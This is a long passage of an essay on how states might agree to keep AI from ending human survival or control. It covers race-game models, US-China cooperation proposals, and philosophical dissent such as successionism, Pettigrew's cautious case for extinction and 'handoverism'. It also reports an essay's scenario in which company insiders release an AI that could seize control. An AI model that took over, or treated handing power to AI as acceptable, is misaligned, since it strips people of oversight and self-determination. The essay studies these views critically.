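A government that thinks losing control is twice as bad as winning is good would therefore keep to a moratorium if it trusted the other side to do the same, but without that trust both sides would race.

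A joint pause is harder to reach when one power has a lead. If the Frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it will pause even if the Laggard races, as long as C is above 1.35. The Laggard will pause too only if C is at least 3.56. Between those values, the Laggard free-rides by racing while the Frontrunner pauses.

The result depends heavily on how much risk a state thinks it is taking for its extra speed. If a government in the level case thinks it can get the same boost with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, C has to reach 6.77 before it will keep a mutual pause. If it sees no risk, no value of C is high enough to make it keep the pause.

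The model also assumes that a rival's victory scores at least 0 and loss of control scores −C. If a government scores both at −C, the moratorium collapses however large C is, because racing alone gives that government a 69 per cent chance of the only good outcome, compared with 50 per cent under a mutual pause.

That happens because a pause in this model still ends with one side winning, which makes it more like a slow, careful race than a negotiated balance. In the LessWrong post, by contrast, a pause means nobody builds superintelligence, so a government that dreads its rival's victory can still accept a pause it can verify. Sharing the benefits would also help. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning (W = 0.7), the first threshold would fall from 1.59 to 0.81.

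### Is the perceived cost rising?

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there is little room for a moratorium now, but argue that the perceived harm of losing control is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. They also cite an American executive order on AI safety, a declaration by 28 countries at the first global AI safety summit, and a 2024 agreement to form a network of national safety institutes.

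This is good evidence that concern spread quickly from researchers to governments. But most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures C. A voter can worry about extinction without having a view on how it compares with beating China. Newer American polls suggest that the worry has lasted. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly.

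C is also a ratio, so it stays the same if the perceived value of winning rises as fast as the perceived harm of disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government set on winning whatever the consequences would be unlikely to do. They worry that American talk of a race could still push China into one.

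### Shared danger and the incentive to race

In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, bases the case for cooperation on common ground in ethics. Wong starts with disagreements about alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people want. If a chatbot keeps its users happy by flattering them, for example, some people will say it promotes the wrong kind of happiness, and others will say the happiness won't last. But Wong argues that on every account of alignment, an AI that threatens the continued existence of the human species is deeply undesirable.

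Wong proposes three joint projects for the US and China. A committee of officials and outside experts would keep an up-to-date list of warning signs, such as AI systems seeking power, and give scientists a safe channel for reporting them. The two governments would track and neutralise dangerous AI agents released by third parties. Their universities would work together more openly on existential risk. Wong is "cautiously hopeful", partly because Trump said in May 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had discussed possible guardrails.

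The common ground Wong identifies concerns survival more than control. It does not clearly rule out a flattering AI that ran the world and kept everyone alive. Still, others share the hope that a common danger can bring the two countries together. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that rivals may start negotiating simply because they see the same threat.

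Rival powers that see the same threat may still break a deal. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show why with a simple model of two countries. Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain worth 30. If either country speeds up, the added danger harms both. When that harm is 25 for each country, each speeds up whatever the other does, and both end up 25 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can persist even when both countries fully understand the danger. If the harm is above 30, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too.

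Countries can respond to each other over time, which might help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any moment. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

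Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective disaster rate from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) and lasting joint restraint is not. Between that level and (1 − g)α, either can be an equilibrium. Above (1 − g)α, restraint remains an equilibrium but all-out racing does not. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research makes the technology safer and also lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

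Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its most advanced systems for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint may last only if the rival can respond soon enough. Fear of disaster can replace trust only when the risk is high and both governments agree that it is.

This objection applies less to Wong's proposals than to a moratorium, because a country can share warning signs and keep building AI. Rendall and colleagues go further and argue that each state should want to give away its solutions to alignment, since a rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cautions that safety technology often has military uses too. Making an AI system follow orders more reliably, for example, would also make it a better weapon.

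## Views that do not put human survival or human control first

The models of an AI race treat loss of human control as bad and differ only in how bad they assume it is. Some people would consider it neutral or even good, and no estimate of the danger would persuade them to stop racing. Others would not mind a world without humans, or value something else more than survival. The argument for a minimal survival standard allows for all these people by claiming only that almost everyone would agree to it.

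### Dying out and being gone

Extinction could be bad because of what happens to people while humanity dies out, or because there are no people afterwards. Someone can dread a painful death without minding being dead, and people can take the same attitude to their species.

Hardly anyone disputes that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it makes people suffer or die early against their will. Even most people who would like humanity to end accept this claim, which has been called the "consensus view". If an AI killed everyone in a week, for example, billions of people would suffer and lose decades of life.

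Moral views disagree about whether human extinction would be bad apart from the harm to people alive at the time. On some views, including Finneron-Burns's contractualism, only that harm counts. Ord and many others also count the loss of everything humanity might have gone on to do. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one with them, although most also think it would be wrong to bring it about by killing.

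Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument without pressure, to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. People who count only harm to the living would find little to object to. Ord would call it a disaster, and a pro-extinctionist would be pleased. This outcome fails the minimal survival standard because humanity does not survive, so the consensus view cannot fully justify that standard. The consensus view alone could justify a rule against AI systems that kill people.

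### Arguments for a world without people

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. For a person who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If the same person never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of their pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it. He thinks the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. On this view, even a person whose life is blissful except for a single pinprick is harmed by coming into existence.

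The asymmetry fits some widely shared judgements. Most people think a couple should not have a child who would live in agony, but few think a couple must have a child because it would be happy. People feel sorry for those suffering on a distant island, but they do not mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

But these judgements have other explanations. Perhaps people have a strong duty not to cause harm and a much weaker duty to create benefits. That would explain the couple's choices without assuming that absent pain is good even when nobody exists to benefit from it. A critic can also say that absent pain is merely "not bad", just like absent pleasure. On that view the asymmetry disappears, and a good life can be worth starting.

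Benatar's conclusion is about starting lives, however, and people already alive usually have an interest in continuing to live. He accepts extinction by not having children but opposes extinction by killing, which is the kind an AI catastrophe would cause. He also allows that having a few more children might be justified if it spared the last generation a miserable end.

Strong negative utilitarians think only reducing suffering matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that, on this view, a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly destroy humanity would have a duty to use it. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who gives priority to reducing suffering, has replied that ordinary utilitarians face a similar problem, because their theory could require killing everyone to make room for happier beings. In practice, people who want above all to reduce suffering have good reasons to avoid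 violence. An attempt to end the world would probably fail and cause immense suffering, and it would turn everyone else against them.

Some environmentalists want humanity to die out for the sake of other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". A fringe group called the Gaia Liberation Front wants everyone killed, so it rejects even the consensus view. Deep ecology, which values non-human life for its own sake, is usually milder. The platform that Arne Næss and George Sessions wrote for it in 1984 called for a much smaller human population in which human life and cultures would still flourish. A deep ecologist who holds this view can accept the first premise and still object to a standard that an AI transition could meet while wiping out most other species.

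### How caution could favour extinction

The formula for the value of survival, d(s − e), compares extinction with the average of all possible futures. A cautious person may care more about avoiding the worst futures than about the average. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that such caution can make extinction preferable to survival.

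Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The table lists his values and probabilities, and the weight a moderately cautious person gives each future.

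| Future | Value | Probability | Cautious weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The weights come from a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An outcome's weight is R(p) − R(q), where p is the probability of doing at least that well, q is the probability of doing better, and R is a function that transforms probabilities. If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x^k, where a k above 1 means caution, and the table uses k = 1.5. A birdwatcher this cautious would value a coin toss between seeing 100 new species and seeing none the same as seeing about 35 for certain.

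By ordinary averages, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion happy years. With the cautious weights, the miserable future counts nearly five times as heavily as the happy one, and the whole prospect scores about minus 1.1 trillion. Extinction scores slightly above zero, so the cautious donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew also argues that people who are not cautious themselves may have to choose the same way. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous slope. Five would risk it to reach the summit and three would rather turn back. The leader can't consult them but knows what they would say. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for a group and might seriously harm its members should give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Most people are fairly cautious, and a decision about extinction affects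 everybody.

The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure. If the chance of the miserable future is 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same donor should try to prevent extinction. The answer also reverses if art and knowledge make the happy future three times as good. Pettigrew found that it reverses quickly at this level of caution if both charities also spend money on making the future better, though a slightly more cautious donor would still choose the Quiet End Foundation. Changing the current risk of extinction does not affect the ranking. He leaves open whether people should accept the conclusion or take it as proof that something is wrong with the utilitarian assumptions behind it.

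Pettigrew suggests that most people in the miserable future might be slaves of a small oligarchy. Humanity would survive and humans would be in control, so his worst case meets the minimal survival standard. Anyone who shares his cautious donor's priorities has little reason to accept that standard unless it comes with some protection against such a regime.

### Freedom, faith and honour

People who want humanity to survive may still be unwilling to sacrifice everything else for it. In 1958 Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, said that if the Soviet Union rejected every reasonable disarmament proposal, he would favour disarming the West alone, even if this led to Communist rule over the world. The American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked this position in the magazine *The New Leader*, where the two exchanged articles for several months.

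Russell thought that Communist rule would be terrible but would eventually end, as earlier tyrannies had, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction. Hook doubted that the West had to choose between Communist rule and extinction. He argued that it could probably avoid both war and surrender if it was ready to fight, and that announcing it would give in would invite threats. Russell had made a similar argument in the late 1940s, when he favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons.

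That part of Hook's case is about strategy, and someone who puts survival first could agree with it. But Hook also thought that free people should accept the risk of nuclear war if the only alternative was totalitarian rule. In his view, people who want to stay alive above all else will betray every cause and every person to do so. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued in the same year that totalitarianism threatened what makes life worth living, while the bomb threatened life itself.

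Religious belief can also make extinction seem less bad. Geoffrey Fisher, then Archbishop of Canterbury, said that the worst the bomb could do was sweep a great many people at once into the next world, where they would all have to go anyway. The Thomists Riedener describes, who think humanity has a duty to continue, would strongly disagree, but they too would refuse to lie or kill for the sake of survival.

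A person who dies for freedom or faith normally gives up only their own life. A government that risks nuclear war also risks the lives of children and of people in neutral countries, who may not share its cause. Hook could reply that surrendering would also mean deciding for these people. Russell's answer also depends on tyranny ending, which might not happen if AI allowed a regime to watch everyone. Someone with Hook's values could still support a rule against a danger that threatens both sides, but could not accept a standard that requires only survival and human control.

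### Welcoming a successor

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. In the 1980s, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec described robots as humanity's "mind children", who would inherit the world as ordinary children do. Parents don't usually think it tragic that their children will outlive them and know more than they did. If people matter because they think, feel and create, it seems arbitrary to insist that only beings with human bodies may do so.

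Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, also appeals to evolution. Humans took over from earlier species, and Sutton considers it arrogant to think our form should last forever. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay that attacks this outlook, quotes him as saying "we should not resist succession". Asked about human extinction, he said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK."

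Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur and writer, wants humanity's successor to be an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future in their place. Because an AI could be powerful without being conscious, he does not want humanity to rush. A successionist with this view could support a moratorium on superintelligence, at least until people knew how to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one.

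Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, answer successionists on similar grounds in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They care about non-human minds and hope people will build some that surpass our own. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to have little interest in anyone's flourishing, and perhaps no feelings of its own. They think it would kill everyone, spread through the galaxy and prevent other civilisations from arising, leaving nobody to enjoy the result. They also reject a future that locks in the values of people alive today.

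This reply works only on successionists who care what the successor is like. It has little force against AI Frontiers' other group, the accelerationists, who value intelligence, complexity and the use of energy, because a lifeless machine civilisation might have plenty of all three. The reply also leaves open what should happen once people know how to build a good successor. Yudkowsky and Soares might then be willing to let it take humanity's place, which the minimal survival standard would still forbid.

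### The charge against utilitarians

*Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarians at AI companies are more dangerous than accelerationists. It criticises total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, regardless of which species has it. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory would favour giving the resources to them. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. It argues that most utilitarians would choose the AIs if the compromise failed.

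The essay then describes a scenario in which voters decide to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians at a company might see this as a terrible loss for future AIs and release a system that could take control, knowing it might eventually lead to human extinction. The essay calls their influence an "insider threat" and recommends that the US government consider blocking it.

The evidence that such people exist in large numbers is thin. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, has estimated that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because it would be fitter to survive, but these are one person's estimates. The essay also lists a shared house and two marriages as personal connections between Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited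 resources. Such connections are very weak evidence of what anyone believes. The essay quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, as saying that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, but notes that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. It also states that possibly none of the people it names endorse human extinction.

The philosophical part of the charge is stronger. Total utilitarianism implies that replacing humans could be right, but that alone does not make a utilitarian reckless. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for a total utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A utilitarian who thinks a rushed superintelligence would probably create no happiness therefore has an overwhelming reason to wait. A utilitarian who is confident that a particular AI is conscious, happy and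 kind is more worrying.

### Handing over decisions

Far more people seem to want humanity to survive but doubt that it should stay in charge. Critics call this view "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a recent essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". In 2022 Alexander had advised campaigners to lead with the danger of everyone dying. The two positions are consistent, because a person can want humanity to survive without wanting it to stay in control.

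The subject became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. As Mills described it, the case for handing over authority resembles the case for self-driving cars. Once a machine demonstrably saves more lives than a human would, refusing to use it looks irrational or even unethical.

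Mills also listed remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using judgements derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

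Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had recently supported human control, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

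Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

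The first article's headline used the phrase "surrendering human free will", while its text described a view that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power". People already surrender some decision-making power when they let software land a plane, so the reporting could be accurate and Amodei's denial sincere. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. These sources do not establish what most of the company's staff think.

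Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but it blurs when the tasks are important enough. An AI that allocates a country's hospital beds or drafts its budget is completing a task. If officials approve whatever the AI proposes because they cannot follow its reasoning, they still formally govern. The Singapore Consensus would count such approval as passively ceding control.

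### How much the dissent matters

Few people surveyed by Coleman and colleagues called extinction good. Antinatalists and voluntary extinctionists have little say over AI, and most of them would oppose an AI that killed people, so they do little to weaken a policy against that kind of catastrophe. Successionists also seem rare, but some of them have influence over AI. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* repeats a *New York Times* account in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans over digital life. Teslo reports that Musk has since described superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

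Handover appears to have more than fringe support. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, though this was the impression of someone who had recently moved to San Francisco, not a count. Mowshowitz notes that two prominent alignment researchers, Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, reject handover.

People can expect a handover to AI without wanting one, and this may be a larger problem than support for it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Ball urged his audience to reject it, and later published the lecture as an essay. One employee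 of a large AI lab told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know handover is unwelcome but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is to avoid building superintelligence. If he is right, a company could bring about a handover even if all its employees believed humans should keep control.

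Defenders of a minimal standard might call the dissenters unreasonable. Rawls set aside views he considered unreasonable when he looked for principles that citizens could share, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said he was concerned with arrangements for continued existence, not with those of a suicide club. This may be a fair way to decide whom a treaty has to satisfy, but it doesn't show which step in Benatar's argument is wrong. This reply is even weaker against Pettigrew, who starts from the moral assumptions of people who want to prevent extinction. A government doesn't have to refute either of them before it bans machines that could kill everyone.

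Supporters of handover are harder to exclude, because they want people to live and can often point to lives that AI would save. An appeal to democracy doesn't rule them out either. If voters chose to give a well-tested AI the final say, Amodei's principle of legitimate democratic processes might allow it, while the minimal survival standard would forbid it. A defender of the standard could answer that today's majority has no right to make a choice that later majorities cannot reverse. But someone who trusts the AI more than future voters has no obvious reason to accept such a substantial claim about political authority.

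## What kind of agreement this would be

Even without the dissenters, "everyone agrees on survival" can mean several things. Two governments might sign the same ban on a dangerous kind of AI, one because it fears its rival and the other because it thinks the technology is morally wrong. An outsider couldn't tell their motives from the text, and probably not from their behaviour in the first year. The difference would show when one of them became strong enough to break the ban safely, or stopped believing in the danger.

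### From survival to rules

Thomas Hobbes developed his political theory around the time of the English Civil War, when, as Rawls (1987) explains in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, religious sects were in conflict, and so were the Crown, the aristocracy and the middle classes. Hobbes thought all they shared was a fear of death and a desire for a comfortable life. From this he argued that people should obey any ruler who could keep order, even an absolute one. A minimal premise can therefore lead to an extreme conclusion, which matters when somebody proposes sweeping powers to prevent extinction.

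H. L. A. Hart got a more modest result from the same starting point in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Older theories of natural law gave human life a grander purpose, which included cultivating the intellect for Aristotle and knowing God for Aquinas. Hart kept only survival, relying on the fact that most people want to live, "even at the cost of hideous misery". He then added five more facts and worked out which rules any lasting society would need.

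- **People are vulnerable.** They can kill one another, so they need rules against violence. A species with thick enough shells could do without them.
- **They are roughly equal.** Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long, and everyone has a reason to accept mutual restraint.
- **Their altruism is limited.** Angels would need no rules and devils would keep none. Ordinary people need rules and are capable of keeping them.
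- **Resources are limited.** Crops grow only if other people leave the field alone, which requires some form of property. Once people divide up the work, they also need a way to make binding promises.
- **Their understanding and willpower are limited.** Most people can see that the rules benefit them, but some will cheat. Society needs organised punishment so that those who obey don't lose out to those who don't.

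Hart called the resulting rules the minimum content of natural law. A society can satisfy them by protecting only enough people to keep the system running, while oppressing the rest. Hart's examples were slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. An agreement on AI could have the same flaw. Two great powers could keep AI from killing anyone in either country while each used it to oppress its own population.

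### States and machines

Hart's argument depends on facts that he said could have been different, and some of them are different in relations between states. Nuclear powers can destroy each other, but a small country may be unable to do a large one much harm. Hart thought this inequality was one of the things that distinguished international law from the law within a country. For centuries it had made organised sanctions impossible and had confined international law to matters that did not touch "vital" issues. He left open whether atomic weapons, once every state had them, would correct this inequality.

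The other three facts apply fairly well to states. Governments care a little about foreigners, they compete for land and energy, and they give in to short-term temptation. But states lack Hart's remedy for temptation. *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?* quotes a passage that compares the rules between states to those of a simple society, because states have no common legislature, no courts that they must obey and no central system of sanctions. A rule meant to prevent extinction concerns the most vital issue there is, so it belongs to the part of international law that Hart considered weakest.

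Hobbes thought kings needed a common ruler less than ordinary people did, because their subjects could still farm and trade even though kings were always ready for war with one another. That is less reassuring when one war, or one accident with AI, could kill the subjects too.

One of Hart's hypothetical cases fits machines, although he did not discuss them. He imagined a few men "immensely stronger than others and better able to dispense with rest". They would have much to gain from aggression and little from compromise, and punishment would not work on them. The weak could only submit on the best terms they could get. A superintelligence would not need sleep, and if it could copy itself, people might be unable to stop it by switching off one machine. If its aims conflicted with people's, they could not rely on mutual restraint for protection.

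Hart observed limited altruism in people, so his reasoning does not settle whether an AI's aims would conflict with ours. An AI might be more altruistic than any human or not altruistic at all. Supporters of handover in effect expect one of Hart's angels. His argument gives everyone else a reason to agree on rules about AI with one another before any machine is that powerful, because afterwards they may have nothing to bargain with.

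### Four kinds of agreement

A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Rawls's standard case is a treaty between two states with opposed aims, drafted so that neither would gain by breaking it. Both remain willing to pursue their aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

In an overlapping consensus, the parties endorse the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls imagined three citizens who support the same basic liberties. The first belongs to a religion that teaches toleration, the second follows the philosophy of Kant or Mill, and the third thinks the political values are sufficient without a deeper theory.

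The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people agree on a rule or practice but not on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to tell how supporters of opposed ideologies had accepted a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer described thin morality as what strangers recognise in one another's moralities when something is obviously wrong. He thought that people first learn the detailed, "thick" morality of their own society. In 1989 he watched television pictures of people marching in Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice", and he knew at once what they meant. The marchers wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. They had not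 agreed on a theory of justice, and they might well disagree later about how to pay for health care.

| Kind | What the parties agree on | Why each complies | If power shifts | If beliefs shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modus vivendi | The terms of a truce | Breaking it would cost more | A party that can now win may leave | A party that no longer fears the consequences may leave |
| Overlapping consensus | Moral principles | Its own moral or religious views support them | It should hold | It fails only if parties give up the principles |
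| Incompletely theorised agreement | A specific rule or practice | Each has its own reasons, which may be selfish or moral | It depends on those reasons | The parties may split over cases the rule did not foresee |
| Thin morality | A few obvious wrongs | Each recognises the wrong from within its own culture | The conviction survives, but may not restrain the powerful | It holds for clear cases and gives out when details matter |

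An agreement can be of more than one of these kinds. People's motives distinguish a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus, while an agreement is incompletely theorised because of what the parties have left unsettled. A treaty can therefore be both a modus vivendi and incompletely theorised.

### Can a truce last?

Rawls thought a modus vivendi could not be stable, and gave the example of religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either side would have stopped once it became dominant. Rawls therefore proposed testing an arrangement by asking whether each party would still support it if that party became dominant.

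Rawls also thought a truce could grow into something better. Most people's religious and moral views are loose enough that they can accept a political arrangement without checking whether it follows from their doctrine. If it works, they come to value it and to trust others who keep it. When they later notice a conflict with their doctrine, they may revise the doctrine. But Rawls was describing citizens who live under the same institutions for generations, and rival states worried about AI may not have that long.

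In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray defended modus vivendi as an ideal in its own right. He argued that there are many good ways to live, that some of them cannot be combined or ranked, and that people will therefore always have reason to live differently. He thought that even agreement on justice would not end their conflicts, since the two sides in Northern Ireland, for example, could appeal to the same principles and reach opposite verdicts. Gray concluded that "we do not need common values in order to live together in peace", only common institutions.

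A truce also has some practical advantages. In remarks republished by Noema, Gray favoured political settlements that people can renegotiate as their values, and even their technology, change. Sala (2013), in *The place of unreasonable people beyond Rawls*, defends a stable modus vivendi because it can include people whom an overlapping consensus would leave out. If an AI treaty needs both Washington and Beijing, its drafters can't be very selective about each side's motives. But Sala notes in the introduction *Focus on modus vivendi* that an agreement which demands less also guarantees less stability.

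Gray's critics doubt that everyone wants peace enough. Hausheer, reviewing Gray's book in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, points out that a warrior nation might prefer to dominate others or go down fighting. Ferrara (2018), in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, asks why the United States and tiny San Marino, with such unequal stakes, should feel equally bound by the same terms. He thinks Gray's account of stability relies on a balance of power. He also finds Gray's account inconsistent, because Gray says that "universal human values" limit which truces are acceptable, but people would have to accept those limits on principle, which brings back the moral agreement Gray wanted to do without.

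Defenders of a minimal survival standard can rely on Gray only in part. He thinks neither peace nor justice has automatic priority, whereas the standard makes survival and control a condition that no other good can outweigh.

Basu (2021) replies to Rawls more directly in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, arguing that even purely self-interested citizens can keep a democracy stable when power changes hands. Drawing on work by Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast, she gives four conditions. Rules must limit what the government can do. Each group must also expect to be better off under the agreement in the long run, be willing to defend the parts that protect others, and expect other groups to do the same. A party that loses an election then has reason to accept defeat, because it expects to benefit from the system later.

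That reasoning is harder to apply to a race for superintelligence. A government that expects permanent dominance if it wins doesn't need to consider how its rivals would treat it if they later became dominant. Basu's second condition would therefore fail when the agreement mattered most.

On the other hand, a shift in power alone would threaten an AI agreement less than it threatened the religious truce. A Catholic majority could suppress Protestants without much danger from its own faith, but a state that pulls far ahead in AI could still lose control of its own systems, so it would still have a reason to cooperate. If its government became confident of keeping control, however, it would have little selfish reason left to hold back.

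### A ban on AI control of nuclear launch

Suppose two nuclear powers promise that only a person may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. That promise could be any of the four kinds of agreement, and its wording might be the same in each case.

As a modus vivendi, the ban lasts as long as each government thinks it is safer with it. Suppose a government believes that giving AI control would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of starting a war by mistake, and that keeping a person in charge adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk that a rival destroys its missiles before anyone can respond. If it considers the two disasters equally bad, it will keep the ban. If the rival then deploys faster missiles and the risk of such an attack rises to 1 in 500, the government will want to break the ban, although its values haven't changed. Better software could have the same effect by reducing the risk of starting a war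 by mistake to 1 in 20,000.

If the ban were an overlapping consensus, it would survive the faster missiles. Officials in one country might believe on religious grounds that only a being with a conscience may take life. Those in the other might believe that somebody must answer to the public for a war. Both would keep a person in charge even at some extra risk to their own country, which is a lot to ask of a government. They would also need to agree on what counts as a human decision. Rawls thought that agreement on principles is worthless without agreement on how to assess evidence and apply the principles. If an officer has ninety seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, the two governments could easily disagree about whether the officer or the machine is deciding. Overlapping consensus is also an imperfect fit here, because Rawls designed the idea for the basic institutions of a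 democracy and only hoped to extend it to relations between states.

The governments could instead agree that two officers must confirm every launch order by hand, without stating their reasons. One might worry about software faults, while the other doesn't want its commanders to lose authority. This incompletely theorised agreement works well until engineers propose an AI that can cancel a launch but never start one. The first government may welcome the extra safeguard, but the second will object to a machine that can overrule a general. They have no shared reason to appeal to, so they have to negotiate again.

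As thin morality, the ban expresses the conviction that it is wrong to let a machine start a nuclear war, which people in many countries would probably recognise at once. This would give campaigners at home and abroad a common cause, and a government that broke the ban would have trouble explaining itself. But countries would still need inspectors, and they would still have to settle whether AI may sort the radar data that officers rely on.

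A real ban would probably combine different kinds of agreement. Generals might support it out of fear and the public out of conviction, while diplomats might avoid asking either group for its reasons. Once the generals were no longer afraid, how long the ban lasted would depend on how much influence the public had over them.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

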